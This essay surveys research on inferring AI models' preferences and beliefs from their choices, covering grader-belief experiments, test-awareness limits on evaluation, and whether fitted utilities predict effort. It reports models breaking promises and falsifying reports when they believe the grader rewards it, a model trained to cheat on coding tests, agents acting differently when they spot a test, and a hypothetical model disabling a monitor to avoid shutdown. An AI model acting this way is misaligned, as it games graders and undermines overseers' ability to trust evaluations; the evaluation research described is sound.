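Even if the researcher knows the planner, an agent's choice between two actions depends both on what it wants and on what it expects each action to lead to. Suppose honest work is worth 0 to the agent, and cheating brings a gain of 2 if nobody notices and a loss of 8 if somebody does. With logistic noise and a noise scale of 1, two quite different agents cheat equally often:

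| | Agent that expects detection | Agent that dislikes cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, in its view | 50% | 10% |
| Expected gain from cheating | −3 | +1 |
| Dislike of cheating itself | 0 | 4 |
| Overall value of cheating | −3 | −3 |
| How often it cheats | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| How often it cheats if it learns that nobody checks | 88% | 12% |

To separate these agents, the researcher has to change what they believe.

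The ambiguity is general. An observer can multiply the probability of any state of the world by some factor and divide every utility in that state by the same factor, and each option's expected utility stays the same:

Σ p(s) × u(x, s) = Σ [k(s) × p(s)] × [u(x, s) / k(s)].

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(x, s) is the utility of option x in that state. The factors k(s) can be any positive numbers for which the new probabilities add up to 1. For the agent that expects detection, a 50% chance of losing 8 contributes −4 to the total, and so does a 10% chance of losing 40. If the gain from undetected cheating also falls from 2 to 1.11, the total is still −3. The total stays the same for every option on every menu, so we can't detect the change from choice frequencies.

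Decision theorists usually rule this out by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. For example, a person might value $10 equally on rainy and dry days. If they are indifferent between getting $10 if it rains and a 30% chance of $10, they must think the chance of rain is 30%. It is harder to find a prize that an AI agent would value equally whether or not someone is watching.

If the researcher already knows the utility, choices can reveal beliefs. Levine describes a theorem of this kind by Richens and Everitt and illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. The researcher gradually raises the probability that this variable favors one treatment until the agent switches to it. If the agent only wants to cure patients, the probability at which it switches shows how effective it thinks the treatments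 are. But if it also likes one treatment for being gentler, the same probability implies different beliefs.

Researchers can also ask for the beliefs separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses. A model that is equally willing to diagnose a disease and to rule it out may think the patient has a 50% chance of having it and treat both errors as equally bad. Or it may think the chance is 20% and treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers asked four language models for a probability in one prompt and a decision in another, then fitted a logit model to estimate the penalty each model implicitly assigned to each type of error and to deferring the decision.

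Together with the stated probabilities, the fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions, but self-reports still look like a poor guide.

The estimates barely changed when the researchers added random errors to the stated probabilities. A systematic error would matter more. If a model's stated probability is 20% but its decisions reflect a probability of 50%, the researcher will overestimate the relative disutility of a missed case by a factor of four.

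Changing a model's beliefs can also change its apparent preferences. When Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the question, even one the model itself had given earlier, the models became more decisive, as if they had become more averse to deferring. The researchers had predicted how much accurate probabilities would improve decisions if the models' preferences stayed the same, but these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements.

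### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs to find out whether the models were trying to do what people wanted or to get high scores from their grader, the automated process that rates answers in training. The two aims lead to different behavior only if the model believes they conflict.

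Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards would be the simplest approach, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred instead of the style that, according to the prompt, the grader rewarded. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents about what the grader rewards. None of the documents described an AI system acting on this information, because the models might then have just imitated that behavior.

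Early trials changed beliefs about one party at a time, and failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. A model that adopts the grader's favorite style might likewise be trying to please users, if it infers that they want that style too.

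The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it could complete its task only by using that tool.

This comparison measures how much more strongly the grader's approval pulls on the model than the leadership's does. Let c be the model's general lean toward breaking the promise, g the pull of the grader's approval and d the pull of the leadership's, all in units of the noise scale. If each pull is equally strong whether it favors breaking or keeping the promise, the log odds of breaking it are c + g − d for the first copy and c − g + d for the second. The difference is 2(g − d), so c, which includes any dislike of lying for its own sake, cancels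 out.

The table shows results for an early and a late checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3. Both come from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

| | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

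By the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. Less noise could also increase the difference in log odds without any change in preferences, but the noise scale would have had to fall by more than 80% between the two checkpoints to explain the whole increase.

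The method also worked fairly well on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the results showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had led it to cheat on coding tests. This version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

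The method can still miss reward-seeking. Models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task, so a small difference might only mean that the documents had little effect. The training could also have side effects. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably by drawing attention to honesty. Such a shift cancels out only if it is equally large in both copies.

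A large difference doesn't show why the model favors the grader. The model's goal may be approval itself, or it may have another goal and expect a low score to lead developers to modify it. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the model under another pair of opposite beliefs, this time about what happens to models that score badly.

### When behavior depends on signs of a test

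Even a researcher who knows what an agent believes and wants in a test may not know how it behaves elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this under three assumptions:

- The researcher observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The agent's policy may respond to signs of being tested, such as the style of the prompt.
- At least two possible policies behave identically in every tested interaction but differently in some others.

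No test result can then favor one of these policies over the other. Each response in the test has the same probability under both policies, so every possible set of results does too.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and would follow from it even if agents could never recognize a test. Test awareness matters because it makes such pairs of policies more plausible. Normally, a researcher can argue that an agent will treat an untested case like the similar cases in the test. That argument is much weaker if the agent's behavior can change exactly when the signs of a test disappear.

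Santos-Grueiro gives the example of three agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has guardrails, but in real use half of the bridges have none. The first agent avoids the lava everywhere. The second relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third treats guardrails as a sign of a test and takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few of them. All three behave perfectly in the tests. The second agent fails outside the tests without having a hidden goal, so bad behavior there is not enough to prove that an agent has one.

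Some models seem to register that they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about training episodes in which the prompt didn't mention grading and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't write about it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity still found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the episodes in the sample.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information that the agent's observations give it about which setting it is in, measured with natural logarithms and assuming both settings are equally likely. The probability of any type of action can differ between the settings by at most √(2I). Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations, and is the only clue. Then I is about 0.02, and the difference is at most about 20 percentage points. An agent that cheats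 whenever the phrase is missing essentially reaches this limit, since it cheats in 40% of tests and 60% of real conversations.

Making tests more realistic therefore limits how much an agent's average behavior can differ from its behavior in tests. But rare cases barely affect an average. If one real conversation in 10,000 gives the agent a chance to steal money and no test does, the two settings are almost identical by this measure, yet the tests provide no evidence about whether the agent would steal.

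### Predicting choices in a new environment

An agent that ignores signs of testing can still be unpredictable in an unfamiliar environment, even to an observer who knows its utility. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how unpredictable it can be. They assume the agent maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment. The observer also knows these effects, but not the agent's beliefs about why they occur.

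In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The question is which one it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients have that level naturally. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half.

The data don't show how either treatment would work for the other 60% if their blood pressure changed. The AI might believe that B would then help all of them and A none, so that B would work for 80% of patients overall and A for 40%. Or it might believe the reverse, so that A would work for everyone and B for 20%. Both beliefs fit the data. Depending on its beliefs, the AI could expect A's advantage over B to be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

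If 90% of patients naturally had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A would work for at least 90% of all patients and B for at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. In general, behavior is easier to predict when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Observing an agent that also understands other, partly altered environments can narrow the range further. But if the agent learns that something about the patients has changed without learning what, the observer can't rule out any choice.

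The range gets wider if the AI has learned a proxy instead of the intended goal. If the AI's own idea of a good outcome covers at least 90% of the cases in which a patient actually does well, the possible advantage of A over B runs from −64 to +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the range is −100 to +100, so past behavior places no limit on what the AI might prefer.

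### Fitted utilities and the quality of work

A utility function that fits a model's choices between outcomes might be unrelated to how the model acts when it isn't making such choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by promising models outcomes they seemed to want. They first had seven language models choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility function for each model and type of outcome. On average, these functions predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting.

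The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts were paired, with one offering an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts in the same way.

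| First prompt compared with second | First prompt's text wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The models could evidently write better when asked to, and the judges could tell. But promising a preferred outcome made little or no difference. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the effect is about an eighth as large in log odds as that of a direct appeal.

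Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Larger utility gaps did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models were able to write better essays, since the appeal for effort easily beat an ordinary prompt, but the preferred outcomes didn't improve on that prompt. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. This counts against the objection that most of the less preferred outcomes, such as saving people of a less favored nationality, were also good enough to be worth some effort.

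### Where preferences do carry over

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between preferences and some other kinds of behavior. They ranked 72 potential donation recipients by the preferences of five leading models, then asked the models in separate conversations which recipients a user should support. Preferences and advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved less preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

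The advice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking which recipient a user should support is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to give their own opinion. The refusals are stronger evidence because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

Slama and colleagues found that preferences had much less effect when they measured performance. In one experiment, the models answered reading questions, and correct answers would win money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the two that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had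 no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to detect a weak one.

*Value Leakage* (2026) did find an effect in a task with several steps. The task led to a donation, and how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. Preferences may affect what a model decides to do, including whether to refuse or give up, more than how well it does it, which could explain the mixed results.

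*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from separate one-off decisions with those inferred from strategic games. Models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. This difference could also have come from beliefs, since a player's best move in a game usually depends on what it expects the other player to do.

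### What a null result on effort shows

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment supports their conclusion that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other contexts. A researcher who finds that a model ranks one nationality above another shouldn't assume that it will work harder for people of the higher-ranked nationality.

The result is weaker evidence that the models have no goals, or even that they don't care about the promised outcomes. A model that prefers an outcome has a reason to work harder only if it expects better work to make that outcome more likely. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no such reason, even if it strongly prefers to save 1,000 people. So the null result could come from the models' beliefs, which Zhou and Ackerman did not measure.

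The harmful outcomes complicate this explanation because they made the writing worse, so the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor promised. Perhaps models care enough about very bad outcomes to do worse work, even if good outcomes don't improve it. Or perhaps safety training has taught them to respond badly to any mention of a harmful cause, whether or not they believe it. The researchers chose the harmful causes separately and did not include them in the fitted rankings, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

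Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may also have taught models to put in a standard amount of effort unless a user asks for more, which could hide the influence of their preferences. If so, a model might still act on its preferences where that training is weaker or the instructions are ambiguous. Slama and colleagues also suggest that the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to produce consistent rankings but too weak to affect much else. Comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training could help distinguish these explanations.

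A goal can also affect behavior other than writing quality. A model with the goal of avoiding shutdown might write equally good essays for every sponsor and still disable a monitoring tool if it could. A more direct test would give an agent a fixed number of tool calls to divide between two real tasks that benefit different recipients. The researcher could ask the agent in separate conversations whether it expects the benefits to be real, then check whether its fitted utilities predict how it divides the calls.
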